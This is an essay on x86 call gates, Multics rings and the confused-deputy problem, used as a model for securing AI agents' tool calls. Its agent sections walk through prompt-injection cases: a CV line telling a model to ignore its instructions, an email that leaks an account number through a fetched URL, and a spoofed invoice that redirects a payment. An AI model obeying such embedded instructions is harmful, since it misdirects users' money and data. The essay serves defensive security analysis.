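# The x86 call gate as a model for letting AI agents use privileged tools

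## Processor rings, tool-using agents and the comparison between them

A call gate is an entry in a table that an operating system writes for an x86 processor, the kind in most desktop computers and servers. The entry specifies one address in trusted code, and less trusted programs may enter that code only there. The idea goes back to Multics, a time-sharing system that MIT and its industrial partners began building in the 1960s. Since about 2024, researchers have borrowed from the same family of protections to control AI agents. An agent is a language model that calls tools in a loop to complete a task. Its tools may send email, move money or run programs, and some of the text that influences its actions comes from strangers.

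### Rings and system calls

The programs on a computer share its disk, memory and network connection, and the kernel, the core of the operating system, decides which program gets what. This works only if programs cannot bypass the kernel. The textbook chapter *Mechanism: Limited Direct Execution* (Arpaci-Dusseau, 2019) gives the example of a file system that checks permissions before opening a file. If any program could send commands directly to the disk, it could read or write all of it, and the checks would protect nothing. But programs cannot be kept entirely apart without losing some of the value of a shared machine. *A Hardware Architecture for Implementing Protection Rings* (Schroeder and Saltzer, 1972) says that much of this value comes from users building on one another's work, even though they have different goals and answer to different authorities.

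The processor enforces the separation by assigning a degree of trust, called a ring, to whatever code is running. On x86 the rings run from 0, the most trusted, to 3, the least. Most kernels use only these two, running themselves in ring 0 and everything else in ring 3. About 15 machine instructions work only in ring 0, according to Many But Finite's *CPU Rings, Privilege, and Protection*. The processor also restricts access to memory and to the ports that lead to devices. Without the kernel's help, a program in ring 3 cannot open a file, send a packet or print to the screen. The ring depends on the code, not the user, so an administrator's programs also run in ring 3.

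Schroeder and Saltzer defined rings through sets of access rights. If A(n) is the set of rights that code has in ring n, then A(m) ⊆ A(n) whenever m > n. Each ring therefore has at least the rights of every higher-numbered ring. Multics had eight rings. Any procedure may move freely to a higher-numbered ring, since it can only give up rights by doing so, but the hardware has to control moves to lower-numbered rings because they can add rights.

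Programs usually make a controlled move between privilege levels through a system call, a request to the operating system for a service the program may not perform itself. *User Mode II* (2026), a set of lecture notes from the University of San Francisco, traces one through a small teaching kernel. To print 21 characters, the program puts the number 16, which stands for "write", in one processor register and the destination, the address of the text and its length in three others. It then executes a special instruction that raises the privilege level and, in the same step, jumps to an address the kernel chose beforehand. The kernel saves the registers, looks up number 16 in its own table, runs the matching routine and leaves the result where the program will find it. A second special instruction lowers the privilege level and resumes the program.

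The program never chooses an address inside the kernel. A routine that opens files first checks whether the caller has permission, then opens the file. If the program could choose the address, it could set the registers as it liked and jump to the instruction just past the check, and the kernel would open the file. A number is safer than an address because it only selects a row in a table that the kernel owns, and a number with no row produces an error. For the same reason, only the kernel may tell the processor where its entry points are.

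Schroeder and Saltzer wrote that the purpose of a fixed entry point is to give the code that begins there "complete control over the use made of the access capabilities" of its ring. They applied this to user programs as well as kernels. In one of their examples, user A lets user B's programs read a sensitive file only through a program that A has written and that audits each access. Modern x86 kernels seldom use call gates because they have faster instructions for system calls, but with those instructions, too, privileged code fixes its own entry points.

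### The agent loop

On its own, a language model only turns a sequence of text fragments into probabilities for the next one. Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, lets it affect anything outside itself. Bolin, an engineer at OpenAI, describes how this works in Codex, the company's coding agent, in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026). The harness first assembles the context, which is all the text the model receives at one step. The context contains standing instructions, the user's request and a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the arguments it takes. The model then produces either a message for the user or a tool call, which is structured output that names a tool and fills in its arguments. The harness carries out any tool call, appends the result to the context and runs the model again. The loop ends when the model produces a message with no further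 call.

In Bolin's example, the user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README file. The model emits a call to the `shell` tool with the command `cat README.md`, and the harness runs the command and adds the file's text to the context for the next step. Each new context contains the whole previous one, with the latest items added at the end. A sentence from a file read at the third step is therefore still in the context at the thirtieth, unless the harness has shortened the conversation in between.

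Codex labels each item in the context with a role, such as "system", "developer" or "user", to indicate how much weight the model should give it. A processor compares privilege levels in circuitry and blocks any access that fails the check. A role label is part of the model's input, so its effect depends on how well the model learned in training to respect it.

### Prompt injection

In a prompt injection, a model follows instructions embedded in the content it reads "as if the user had given them" (Dongol, 2026, *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*). An outsider can do this without access to the agent by getting text into something the agent will read. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which David C wrote for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. One candidate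 hides a line in a CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview.

Older attacks also passed data off as commands, and programmers learned to stop them. A database can receive a query and its values through separate channels, so that nothing in the values can run as a command. David C argues that a language model has no such channels, since it only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far. Language models may therefore never have a complete defense against injection like the one databases have.

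The harm an injection can do depends on the agent's tools. Dongol studies agents that fix a plan of tool calls before they read anything untrusted. An injection succeeds against such an agent if it causes a call that is not in the plan or corrupts a value that the plan uses. In one of Dongol's examples, an assistant looks up Alice's account number and then summarises an email for her. The email contains an instruction to fetch a web address with the account number written into it. This request, which Alice's task never required, delivers the number to whoever runs the site, even though fetching a page looks harmless.

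### Who plays the kernel?

In the comparison with a call gate, the model is the less trusted code, like a program in ring 3. A tool is the privileged code because it can do things the model cannot, such as charge a bank account. The gate is the tool interface, meaning the names and arguments that the harness accepts. The model can only name a tool and supply arguments, much as a program supplies a number and fills some registers, so it cannot skip a payment routine's checks by starting the routine halfway through. *Governed MCP* (2026), which describes an experimental kernel with a built-in checkpoint for tool calls, draws the parallel: "Tool calls are the syscalls of the agent era".

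The rings in this comparison are metaphorical. A harness and its tools normally run as ordinary programs in the processor's ring 3, often under the same user's account, so the processor's rings don't separate them. Any boundary between an agent's model and its tools is implemented in software.

Published versions of the comparison also differ on which part of an agent corresponds to which part of a computer system. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) treats the model as an untrusted user, the agent's runtime (the harness) as the kernel, tools as system calls and the context as a form of memory. Pirch and colleagues reason that a sound operating system protects itself even when people fall for phishing and install malicious programs, and that an agent's runtime should likewise hold up when someone manipulates the model. *Ring-0 by Default*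 (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) treats the model and its context as the processor, and the agent as a whole as the operating system. In this version, tool calls are still the system-call boundary, but the agent has no inner rings. Every output takes effect with the full authority of the user's account, whatever text led to it, which explains the paper's title.

Pirch and colleagues cast the model as a user without privileges, while Li and colleagues find the agent running in ring 0. These views can be reconciled, because the first describes the standing the model ought to have and the second describes the authority its output has by default. The choice of roles does affect which remedies are considered. Because Pirch and colleagues treat the context as memory, they propose something like the separate memory that an operating system gives each program, so that each tool call has access only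 to the data it needs. Li and colleagues do not analyze the inside of the processor. They take it as given that the model fails to separate instructions from data, and they conclude that the software around it cannot trust its output.

An earlier version of the comparison treated the model itself as the operating system. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) observes that, on this view, models of the time executed every instruction as if in kernel mode, even instructions from outsiders. It proposed training models to defer to the more privileged source when instructions conflict, and OpenAI now trains its models to rank instructions in the order system, developer, user, tool. Shkolnikov, an independent researcher, objects to leaving such rules to the model. His *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) assigns the rings to the channels through which text arrives, and fixed code outside the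 model decides from those channels alone whether to allow an action. He can prove that untrusted text never authorises an action this way, but he can only measure how well the model resists injected text in its written answers. In one test, rewriting the inputs and labelling them by source raised the defended rate from 27% to 94%. *AgentKernel* (2026) instead treats the agent as an application and adds a new kernel underneath to check everything that enters or leaves it.

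The roles that Pirch and colleagues assign are the most useful for studying gates because they include the two things a gate needs, a caller and something worth protecting. Their version also puts the check in the harness, where a programmer can read and test it, whereas a learned ranking of instructions, however strong, remains a tendency of the model.

### An assistant that pays invoices

An office assistant agent might have four tools. `read_email` returns messages from the user's inbox. `pay_invoice` takes a supplier, an amount and an account number, and transfers the money. `send_email` takes a recipient and a text. `run_shell` takes any command and runs it on the user's computer. This combination is realistic. Mellafe Zuvic (2026) notes in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* that agents increasingly read untrusted content while they hold tools for payments and email.

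The user asks the assistant to pay this month's supplier invoices. The model emits a call to `read_email`, and the harness adds the messages to the context. Most are genuine invoices, but one is from a stranger posing as a supplier and asks for this month's payment to go to a different account, whose number it gives. If the model complies, it next emits a call to `pay_invoice` with the right supplier and amount but the stranger's account number.

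That call is well formed, since it names an existing tool and each argument has the right type. The email was unremarkable too. As *AgentKernel* points out, an injected instruction is well-formed data that violates no system-call policy. The user had even asked for this kind of action, which would not be true if the email had led the model to forward the inbox through `send_email` or start a program through `run_shell`. The payment routine began at its first line and ran whatever checks its programmer had put there, as a gate requires, but the money still went to the wrong account. This raises the question of which of a gate's guarantees still hold when the caller is a language model.

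## How an x86 call gate transfers control

Multics let a program enter a more trusted ring only at locations the system had listed in advance. The x86 call gate applies the same rule but records those locations differently.

### Gates in Multics

Multics divided memory into segments, separate arrays of words that held either procedures or data. For each segment that a process could use, the system kept a descriptor, a short record that the processor checked on every access. The descriptor held three flags, for reading, writing and executing, and three ring numbers, which Schroeder and Saltzer label R1, R2 and R3. These numbers set ranges of rings called brackets. If the matching flag was on, code in rings 0 to R1 could write to the segment, code in rings 0 to R2 could read it, and code in rings R1 to R2 could execute it.

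The rings from R2 + 1 to R3 form the gate extension. Code in those rings can execute the segment only by calling it at a gate. The designers required all of a segment's gates to be grouped at its start, so the descriptor needed only a gate count, not a list of addresses.

Suppose a supervisor procedure has R1 = R2 = 1, R3 = 5 and four gates, at locations 0 to 3. It runs only in ring 1. When a user's program in ring 4 calls one of the gates, the processor changes the ring from 4 to 1, the top of the execute bracket. If the program calls location 9, the call fails because that location is not a gate. A call from ring 6 fails at every location because ring 6 lies outside the gate extension. Multics gave rings 6 and 7 no supervisor gates, and Schroeder and Saltzer suggest running students' programs in ring 6 while a grading program runs in ring 4.

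The execute bracket has a lower limit as well as an upper one. The lower limit prevents highly trusted code from accidentally entering a procedure meant for a less trusted ring and running it with too many rights. It is also the top of the write bracket, so at most one ring can both write to a segment and execute it.

Gates could also differ from user to user. Each process had its own set of descriptors, and the numbers in a descriptor came from the segment's access control list, which named the users who could use the segment and how. For example, only system administrators' processes could use the gate for registering new users.

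For a crossing to be safe, the called procedure needs a fixed entry point, working memory that the caller cannot tamper with, and a record of which ring to return to. Multics hardware derived the new stack's location from the new ring number and recorded the caller's ring in a register, so the procedure did not have to rely on the caller for either. A return to a higher-numbered ring needed no gate. The rings protected code only from higher-numbered rings, so callers had to trust the code in lower-numbered ones.

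### Segments and privilege levels on x86

An x86 operating system stores segment descriptors in tables. One table is global, and the system can add local tables to give different tasks different entries. A program refers to a descriptor through a selector, a 16-bit value that identifies one entry.

The processor compares up to three kinds of privilege level, each a number from 0 to 3. The current privilege level (CPL) is the ring of the running code. The descriptor privilege level (DPL) is attached to a segment or a gate. The requested privilege level (RPL) is stored in the lowest two bits of a selector. It applies to that reference and matters mainly when one program passes a reference to another.

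The processor manual from Intel (2023) gives this condition for loading a data segment into a register:

max(CPL, RPL) ≤ DPL of the data segment

A program in ring 3 cannot load a segment with a DPL of 0, while the kernel, at CPL 0, can reach data at every level. The program can set any RPL in its selector, but even with an RPL of 0 it cannot load the segment, because its CPL is still 3.

The rule for moving to another code segment is stricter. Without a gate, the DPL of an ordinary code segment must equal the CPL, so code cannot jump between ring 3 and ring 0 in either direction. The exception is a "conforming" segment, which typically holds code such as a math library. Less privileged code may call it directly, but it runs at the caller's privilege level and so gives the caller no new rights.

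### The contents of a gate

A call gate occupies an entry in the same tables as the segments, but it describes a way into a segment. In its 32-bit form it contains:

- a selector for the code segment that the caller will enter
- an offset, which is the position of the entry point within that segment
- a DPL, which is the least privileged level that may use the gate
- a count of the parameters to copy from the caller, from 0 to 31
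- a type, which determines whether the processor handles values of 16 or 32 bits
- a flag that marks the gate as present.

The operating system can use the last field to track calls through a gate. In Intel's example, it marks the gate as absent, so the next call raises an exception. The kernel's exception handler then adds one to a counter and marks the gate as present again.

To use a gate, a program executes a CALL instruction with a two-part address, a selector and an offset. The offset normally chooses the instruction at which to start, but if the selector leads to a gate, the processor ignores the caller's offset, which can have any value, and uses the one stored in the gate. Intel's manual for the 80386, an x86 processor of the 1980s, explains in the chapter *Segment-Level Protection* that this prevents a caller from landing in the middle of a procedure or an instruction. Because x86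 instructions vary in length, a processor that starts partway through one will read its remaining bytes as a different instruction.

For a CALL, two conditions must hold:

max(CPL, RPL) ≤ DPL of the gate

DPL of the target segment ≤ CPL

The condition on the gate's DPL determines who may use the gate. The condition on the target's DPL prevents a gate from transferring control outward, to less privileged code. Schroeder and Saltzer describe two problems with outward calls. The called procedure may have no access to the arguments its caller passes, and its return would be an inward move, which would need a temporary gate of its own. Multics left such calls to software, while an x86 processor does not allow them. A JMP instruction, which records no return address, also cannot raise the privilege level on x86, even through a gate.

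### Three attempts from ring 3

Suppose the kernel's code segment has a DPL of 0 and the table contains two gates into it. Gate A has a DPL of 3 and leads to a routine that prints a character. Gate B has a DPL of 1 and leads to a routine that initializes a device driver, a service meant only for other parts of the operating system. A program in ring 3, using selectors with an RPL of 3, tries to enter the kernel's code segment in three ways.

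| Attempt | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Call through gate A | max(3, 3) ≤ 3 is true, and 0 ≤ 3 is true | Allowed: the printing routine starts in ring 0 |
| Call through gate B | max(3, 3) ≤ 1 is false | Refused |
| Jump straight to the kernel's code | DPL must equal CPL, but 0 ≠ 3 | Refused |

Each refusal raises a general-protection exception, which passes control to the kernel's handler. The program could not use gate B by setting the RPL to 0, because max(3, 0) is still 3. Code in ring 1 could use that gate, since 1 ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ 1.

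The direct jump fails even if its target is the first instruction of the printing routine, which is the address gate A leads to. The processor compares privilege levels and does not check whether an address is a safe place to start. The operating system chose a safe starting address when it wrote the gate.

### The crossing and the return

When a call through gate A passes the checks, the processor carries out the crossing as part of the same instruction:

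1. It looks up the stack for the new privilege level in the task-state segment, a structure that the operating system fills in for each task.
2. It switches to that stack and saves the caller's stack pointer there.
3. It copies the number of parameters given in the gate from the caller's stack.
4. It saves the address of the instruction after the CALL, so that the routine can return.
5. It loads the code segment and entry point from the gate and starts the routine at its new level.

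The separate stack prevents the caller from controlling the location or size of the privileged routine's working memory. If the routine used the caller's stack, it could crash if the caller had left too little room, and less privileged code could interfere with it by changing values on the stack.

A 32-bit gate can copy up to 31 doublewords (four-byte values). A routine that needs more can take a pointer to a larger structure or use the saved stack pointer to read the rest from the caller's stack. In 64-bit mode the processor copies no parameters, so the routine has to read any stack parameters from the caller's stack itself.

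According to *Segment-Level Protection*, when a program calls through a gate, the processor copies the caller's parameters without examining them, and the called procedure should check that each one is valid. The processor will copy a negative number even if the routine expects a length, and it will copy whatever address the caller chose as a pointer. The stranger's account number in the invoice example is also a parameter, so a gate in front of `pay_invoice` would have delivered it unchanged.

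The routine ends with a far return, which pops the saved address and stack pointer off the privileged stack. The saved code selector contains the caller's privilege level. A far return can change the level only to a less privileged one, and the processor repeats some privilege checks in case the routine has damaged the saved values.

The processor must also clear some segment registers on return, because it checks privilege when a program loads a segment register, not each time the program uses it. If the kernel loaded a register with one of its own data segments and then returned, the ring 3 program could use the register without passing the check. The far return therefore examines four data-segment registers. If one refers to a segment whose DPL is numerically lower than the new CPL, the processor replaces the selector with a null value, and any later attempt to use that register causes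 an exception. Conforming code segments are exempt because they give no extra privilege.

### Keeping the table out of reach

This protection depends on restricting who can write to the descriptor table. A program that could add an entry could create a gate with a DPL of 3 to any kernel address, and the processor would enforce it as strictly as a genuine gate. The email worm Gurong.A did this on Windows by accessing physical memory through a system device and installing its own call gate.

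The operating system therefore keeps the table in memory that ring 3 programs cannot write to. Those programs also cannot point the processor at a forged table, because the instructions that set the location of the global and local tables work only at CPL 0.

Ring 3 programs can use gates in a table that they cannot read, because the processor accesses the table at privilege level 0 when it looks up a descriptor during a call, whatever the program's own level. The lookup does not give the program access to the table's memory.

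Multics had a similar safeguard for its access lists. Code running in ring n could not create an entry with a ring number below n, so it could not give itself access to a more trusted ring.

### One entry and a numbered table

Call gates suited an operating system with several layers. The kernel would run in ring 0, device drivers in ring 1, system services in ring 2 and applications in ring 3, with gates between them. InformIT's *The Bright Parts of x86* attributes their neglect to portability, since many other processors offered only two privilege levels and an operating system meant to run on all of them used only two. Because few systems used call gates, nobody put much effort into making them fast, and their slowness gave programmers another reason to avoid them.

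The speed of a crossing can affect how much code runs with privilege. The first Multics hardware had no direct support for rings, so the supervisor had to assist with every crossing. Schroeder and Saltzer observed that when such calls are slow, designers tend to put several related functions in the supervisor even if only one of them needs protection. In the Multics package for typewriter terminals, only the copying of data through shared buffers and the instruction that started a transfer needed privilege, but the whole package, including the code that converted characters, ran in the most trusted ring.

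Early x86 systems mostly handled system calls as software interrupts, using the same mechanism that handles hardware signals and errors. According to Xen Project's *The Intel SYSRET privilege escalation*, Intel and AMD each found this too slow for programs that make many calls and separately designed faster instructions. Intel's pair is SYSENTER and SYSEXIT, and AMD's is SYSCALL and SYSRET. Systems running in 64-bit mode commonly use AMD's pair, which both companies' processors support in that mode.

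SYSENTER and SYSCALL save time by offering fewer options than a call gate. For a call gate, the processor has to read the gate, the target segment's descriptor and the new stack pointer from memory, and then compare several privilege levels. SYSENTER takes its target and stack from special registers that the kernel has already filled in, and always switches to ring 0. SYSCALL also takes its target from such a register. It saves the return address in one general-purpose register and the processor's status flags in another, then clears whichever flags the kernel has selected. It does not change the stack pointer, an approach that the Linux Plumbers Conference slides *Flexible Return and Exception Delivery (FRED)* describe as "Leave it to software".

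The caller selects a service by its number in the kernel's table, as in the teaching kernel's "write" call. As with a call gate, the central protection is that the caller cannot choose where it enters the kernel, because only ring 0 code can write the registers that hold the entry point. *Kernel Entries*, in the Linux kernel documentation, lists several entry points because 32-bit programs and older instructions have their own, but the kernel sets each one.

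With SYSCALL, the kernel must make some checks that the processor made for call gates. The kernel could give the printing routine's gate a DPL of 3 and the driver routine's gate a DPL of 1, and the processor would block ring 3 programs from using the driver routine's gate. SYSCALL takes every ring 3 program to the same address, and the processor does not distinguish between them. The kernel's code must therefore reject out-of-range service numbers and decide whether the caller may use the requested service. It must also set up a safe stack and restore the caller's stack before returning. A mistake in any of these steps can undo the protection of the fixed entry point.

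### The SYSRET flaw

In June 2012 several vendors disclosed such a mistake in how their systems returned from system calls. The flaw depended on how processors of the time handled 64-bit addresses. They used only the lowest 48 bits and required bits 48 to 63 to be copies of bit 47. An address that meets this requirement is called "canonical", and the processor raises an exception if a program tries to run code at any other address.

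SYSRET takes the return address from a general-purpose register, which can hold any 64-bit value. If the address is not canonical, Intel and AMD processors both raise an exception. An Intel processor checks the address before lowering the privilege level, so the exception occurs in ring 0, whereas an AMD processor lowers the privilege level first and the exception occurs in ring 3.

The order matters because it determines which stack the processor uses. When an exception interrupts ring 3 code, the processor switches to a stack that the kernel has set aside, but when an exception interrupts ring 0 code, it normally keeps using the current stack. SYSRET does not restore the caller's stack pointer, so the kernel must do so before executing it. An attacker could set that pointer to an address in the kernel's memory and then arrange for the system call to return to a non-canonical address. The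 processor, still in ring 0, would save its record of the resulting exception at the attacker's chosen address, overwriting whatever the kernel kept there. The attacker could then use this corruption to gain full control of the machine.

The attacker in this case entered the kernel at the proper entry point and went through all of its checks. The fault was in the return, where the kernel restored the caller's stack before giving up privilege, leaving a gap between the two steps. The far return used with a call gate is designed to avoid this gap, because one instruction restores both the stack pointer and the code address.

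The CERT Coordination Center's *SYSRET 64-bit operating system privilege escalation vulnerability on Intel CPU hardware* (2012) lists FreeBSD, NetBSD, Windows 7, Windows Server 2008 R2 and Xen among the affected systems. Xen is a hypervisor, software that runs several operating systems on one computer, and the flaw let the kernel of a guest system take over the host. Xen's developers fixed it by testing the return address before using SYSRET and using a slower return instruction if the address was not canonical. Linux developers had fixed the flaw in their own kernel in 2006, but the public description made the problem seem specific to Linux, and other developers took little notice.

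Intel called the flaw a software problem, since its processors behaved as its manual said they would. Xen Project replied that AMD had defined the instruction, that Intel plainly meant its version to be compatible, and that most operating systems had independently made the same error. Intel was right about its manual, but Xen Project has the better argument about the design, because a privileged interface that several experienced teams misunderstand in the same way is hard to use safely, even if its manual is correct.

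Intel has since designed a replacement for these crossings. Its *Flexible Return and Event Delivery (FRED) Specification* (2025) describes an instruction for returning to ring 3 that checks the return address and then restores the address, the flags and the stack pointer together. Once an operating system turns FRED on, SYSRET and SYSEXIT stop working, any call through a call gate raises an exception, and no code can enter rings 1 and 2. Phoronix's *Intel FRED Merged For Linux 6.9 As An Important Improvement* reports that Linux added support in version 6.9.

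FRED thus removes the call gate but extends the use of fixed entry. According to Xen Project's *FRED*, the kernel registers a single address, where the processor enters it for every system call, interrupt and exception from ring 3. For events in ring 0, the processor enters 256 bytes after that address. The processor records the type of event. Linux kernel documentation's *Flexible Return and Event Delivery (FRED)* explains that the kernel's software then selects the routine to handle it.

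## How privileged code avoids lending its authority to a caller

A fixed entry point stops a caller from starting privileged code in the wrong place, but it does not restrict the arguments. A caller can enter correctly and pass a reference to something it is not allowed to access. The privileged code does have access, so the operation succeeds unless that code checks that the caller is allowed to use the reference. Security researchers call a privileged program a confused deputy if someone can induce it to use its authority for a party that lacks that authority.

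### The compiler and the billing file

The term comes from Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept its compiler in a directory called SYSX. Anyone who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also kept statistics on the language features people used, in a file called (SYSX)STAT. To let it write that file, Tymshare gave the compiler a "home files license", which allowed it to write to any file in its own directory.

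The company's billing records were in the same directory, in a file called (SYSX)BILL. A user learned this name and gave it as the destination for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which opened the file because the compiler had the license. The debugging output replaced the billing records.

The user had run the compiler normally and supplied the kind of argument it accepts. A call gate in front of the compiler would have allowed the call.

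Hardy considers several checks that the compiler could have made and rejects them all. Refusing every file outside the user's own directory would have blocked people who had good reasons to send output elsewhere. The programmers could not have included a check for SYSX, because that name did not exist when they wrote the output code, and some users might have legitimate access to files there. A check for (SYSX)BILL alone would leave other sensitive files exposed, and someone would have to change the compiler whenever a new one appeared. The output code was correct until Tymshare added the license, and nobody could have discovered the resulting error without examining every place where the compiler wrote to a file.

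In Hardy's diagnosis, the compiler had authority from two sources, the user for writing debugging output and the license for writing statistics, but it could not tell the operating system which applied to a given file. Tymshare added a system call for choosing between the two, so the compiler could open the debugging file with the user's authority, and a request for (SYSX)BILL would fail. However, some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and programs also needed authority over things other than files.

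Hardy's preferred remedy is a capability, a reference that both identifies an object and authorizes its holder to use it. The compiler would hold its own capability for the statistics file, and each user would pass it a capability for the output file. A user without access to the billing file would have no capability for that file to pass. On x86 and in Multics, a reference does not grant access by itself, so the system has to record whose authority applies when privileged code uses a reference it received from someone else.

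### Stamping a selector on x86

On x86 this record is the requested privilege level (RPL), stored in the lowest two bits of a selector. The processor loads a data segment only if max(CPL, RPL) ≤ DPL, where CPL is the privilege level of the running code and DPL is that of the segment. A program in ring 3 gains nothing by lowering the RPL of a selector it uses itself, because its CPL is still 3. But when the kernel uses a selector the program passed to it, the CPL is 0 and only the RPL can restrict access.

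For example, a kernel routine that reads a file into memory takes a file number, a length and a pointer to a buffer, and writes the file's contents to the buffer. A program could instead pass a pointer to the kernel's own file tables. The kernel is allowed to write there, so without a check it would overwrite them with the file's contents.

Intel's processor manual gives a similar example. A data segment, D, has a DPL of 0, and an application in ring 3 has a selector for it. The application cannot load D directly, so it calls the operating system through a gate and passes the selector as a parameter. A well-behaved application first sets the selector's RPL to 3. When the operating system tries to load the selector, the processor computes max(0, 3) = 3, which is greater than D's DPL of 0, so the load fails.

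The application can also set the RPL to 0, giving the selector Intel labels D2. Now max(0, 0) = 0, so the operating system can load D on the application's behalf. The protection fails because the application itself set the RPL, which is supposed to record the caller's privilege.

The operating system can correct that record with the ARPL ("adjust requested privilege level") instruction. ARPL compares the RPLs of two selectors and raises the first to match the second if the first is lower. Otherwise, according to the instruction reference *ARPL*, it leaves the selector unchanged, and a processor flag shows whether it made an adjustment. The operating system uses the caller's saved code selector as the second selector. This holds the caller's true level, and it is saved on a stack that the caller cannot write to. ARPL therefore changes D2's RPL from 0 to 3, and the load fails as it does for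 D1.

ARPL never lowers an RPL, which matters when a selector passes through several procedures. The *80286 and 80287 Programmers Reference Manual* (1987) gives the example of a program at level 3 that passes a selector to a routine at level 2, which passes it to a routine at level 0. The level 2 routine uses ARPL to set the RPL to 3. If the level 0 routine then overwrote the RPL with the level of its immediate caller, the RPL would fall to 2, and the level 3 program could use a segment with a DPL of 2. ARPL instead leaves the RPL at 3, the level of the program that first supplied the selector.

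The manual advises testing a pointer when it first arrives from an untrusted source, because the source may be impossible to identify later. But it also says that pointer validation "is an option of the system designer", who can skip it by setting the RPLs to zero and leaving out ARPL. Well-behaved programs run the same either way, so ordinary testing would not catch a kernel that omitted the step by mistake.

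Few systems use this protection. Karger and Schell (2002) observe in *Thirty Years Later* that operating systems almost never use the x86 segmentation features unless they were built specifically for security, as GEMSOS was. Most kernels accept plain memory addresses from programs. These addresses have no field for a privilege level, so the kernel's own code must check that each one lies in memory the caller may use.

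### The effective ring in Multics

Multics needed the same protection for arguments, and the hardware that Schroeder and Saltzer designed for it keeps the record automatically. Each pointer register contains a ring number as well as an address, and so does each indirect word, a word in memory that gives the address of another word. To pass arguments, a caller builds a list of indirect words and puts the list's address in a pointer register.

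When an instruction uses such an address, the processor calculates an effective ring and checks access as if the code were running in that ring. The effective ring is the maximum of:

- the ring in which the code is running
- the ring number in the pointer register
- the ring number in each indirect word that the processor follows
- the top of the write bracket, R1, of each segment that contains one of those indirect words.

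The last item accounts for possible tampering. Code in any ring up to R1 can write to the segment, so it could have changed the address stored there. The processor does not need to check whether any code did so. The result is the least trusted ring that could have influenced the address.

Suppose a program in ring 4 calls a supervisor procedure in ring 1 and asks it to store a result. The pointer register contains ring number 4. It leads to an indirect word that also contains ring number 4, in a segment that code up to ring 5 can write to. The indirect word gives the address of the destination, which is in a segment that only code up to ring 4 can write to. The processor proceeds as follows:

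1. It starts with the current ring, 1.
2. It takes the pointer register into account: max(1, 4) = 4.
3. It checks that ring 4 may read the indirect word. This succeeds, because the segment's read bracket extends at least as far as its write bracket.
4. It takes the indirect word and its segment into account: max(4, 4, 5) = 5.
5. It compares the effective ring with the destination's write bracket. Since 5 > 4, it refuses the write.

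The processor refuses the write because code in ring 5 might have chosen the address, even though the supervisor procedure and its caller could each have written to the same destination using an address of their own. The risk is realistic, since Schroeder and Saltzer suggest using ring 5 for a program that its user is still debugging or has borrowed from someone untrusted. If the caller had kept its argument list in a segment that only code in rings 0 to 4 could write to, the effective ring would have been 4 and the write would have succeeded.

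A caller cannot defeat the check by giving a false ring number. A program in ring 4 can write a 0 into the ring field of an indirect word, but only in a segment that ring 4 can write to. That segment's R1 is at least 4, so the effective ring is too. The caller can't forge a pointer register either, because these registers never contain a lower ring number than that of the running code. The instructions that load them copy the effective ring along with the address, and whenever control returns to a higher-numbered ring, the processor raises any ring number in them that is too low.

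The supervisor procedure gets this protection automatically. If it copies an argument's address to another register, or stores it in memory and passes it to a third procedure, the ring number stays with the address. The procedure would lose the protection only by deliberately lowering the number, whereas an x86 kernel loses it if its code omits ARPL.

The Multics rule also covers a case that ARPL misses. Suppose an x86 routine at level 2 takes a selector from a table that level 3 programs can write to, and passes it to a routine at level 0. ARPL in the level 0 routine raises the selector's RPL only to 2, the level of the immediate caller. Unless the level 2 routine has already set the RPL to 3, a level 3 program that planted the selector in the table can gain access to a segment with a DPL of 2. In Multics, the table's write bracket would have raised the effective ring.

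Even taking the maximum ring number would not have protected Tymshare's billing file, because the user passed a name, not an address. Multics hardware could check whether the caller was allowed to read the text of the name, but software would still have to decide whose authority to use in opening the file. Taking the maximum also works only because rings are nested, so one of any two rings is always at least as trusted as the other. Two Tymshare customers could each have had files that the other could not access, and no ranking of the two would describe their rights. Schroeder and Saltzer acknowledge that rings do not provide for "mutually suspicious programs" within one process.

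### Argument checks that failed in Multics

The first Multics machine, the Honeywell 645, lacked this hardware and relied on software to check arguments. Karger and Schell published their retrospective with a reprint of the US Air Force's 1974 vulnerability analysis of Multics. The analysts had little time and aimed to find only one weakness in each of three areas: hardware, software and procedures. They found three in the software, including two in which privileged code trusted something its caller controlled.

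The argument validator examined arguments on their way into a more trusted ring. Each group of gates declared how many arguments it expected, their types, and whether it needed to read or write them. The validator copied the argument list into ring 0 so that a program running on another processor could not change the list after the check. It then followed each pointer and confirmed that the calling ring had the necessary access to the segment that pointer referred to.

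But a pointer on the 645 could include a modifier that changed the address each time the processor followed it. An attacker could build a pointer that led the validator to a permitted segment, then led the ring 0 routine to data that only ring 0 could write to. MIT fixed its own system in February 1973 by rejecting pointers with modifiers, and the analysts confirmed the flaw on an Air Force system that did not yet have the fix. They blamed the implementation, not the design, but noted that MIT's change solved only this case and not the general problem of checking arguments.

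The other flaw shows how an attacker can get around a fixed entry point without breaking it. Certain Multics procedures ran in "master mode", in which the processor allowed privileged instructions and did not check access to segments. The hardware let callers enter such a procedure only at location 0, where the first instructions checked that the requested service number was in range. The original design confined these procedures to ring 0. To avoid the overhead of crossing rings, the developers later moved one of them, which handled faults, into the user's ring.

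If the service number was out of range, this procedure jumped to an error routine. It found the routine's address through a register that was supposed to point to the procedure's own data, but the caller could set that register to anything. An attacker could enter at location 0 with an invalid number and make the processor jump, still in master mode, to the middle of another privileged procedure. A suitable instruction there would let the attacker rewrite a segment descriptor and gain access to the segment. The analysts' first attempt crashed the system because they had worked from an outdated program listing. The maintenance staff didn't know about the attack and attributed the crash to a disk error.

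The next Multics machine, the Honeywell 6180, checked arguments in hardware, so it didn't need a separate validator. But hardware checks can also contain mistakes. On the 645, the analysts had found a rare sequence of instructions that made the processor skip its access checks. Honeywell told them informally that engineers had introduced the error in a modification at MIT and then copied it to every other site.

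Other operating systems had the same problem as Multics. *NBSIR 76-1041*, a 1976 report from the US National Bureau of Standards, begins its list of operating-system flaws with incomplete and inconsistent parameter validation.

### Argument checks that failed in enclaves

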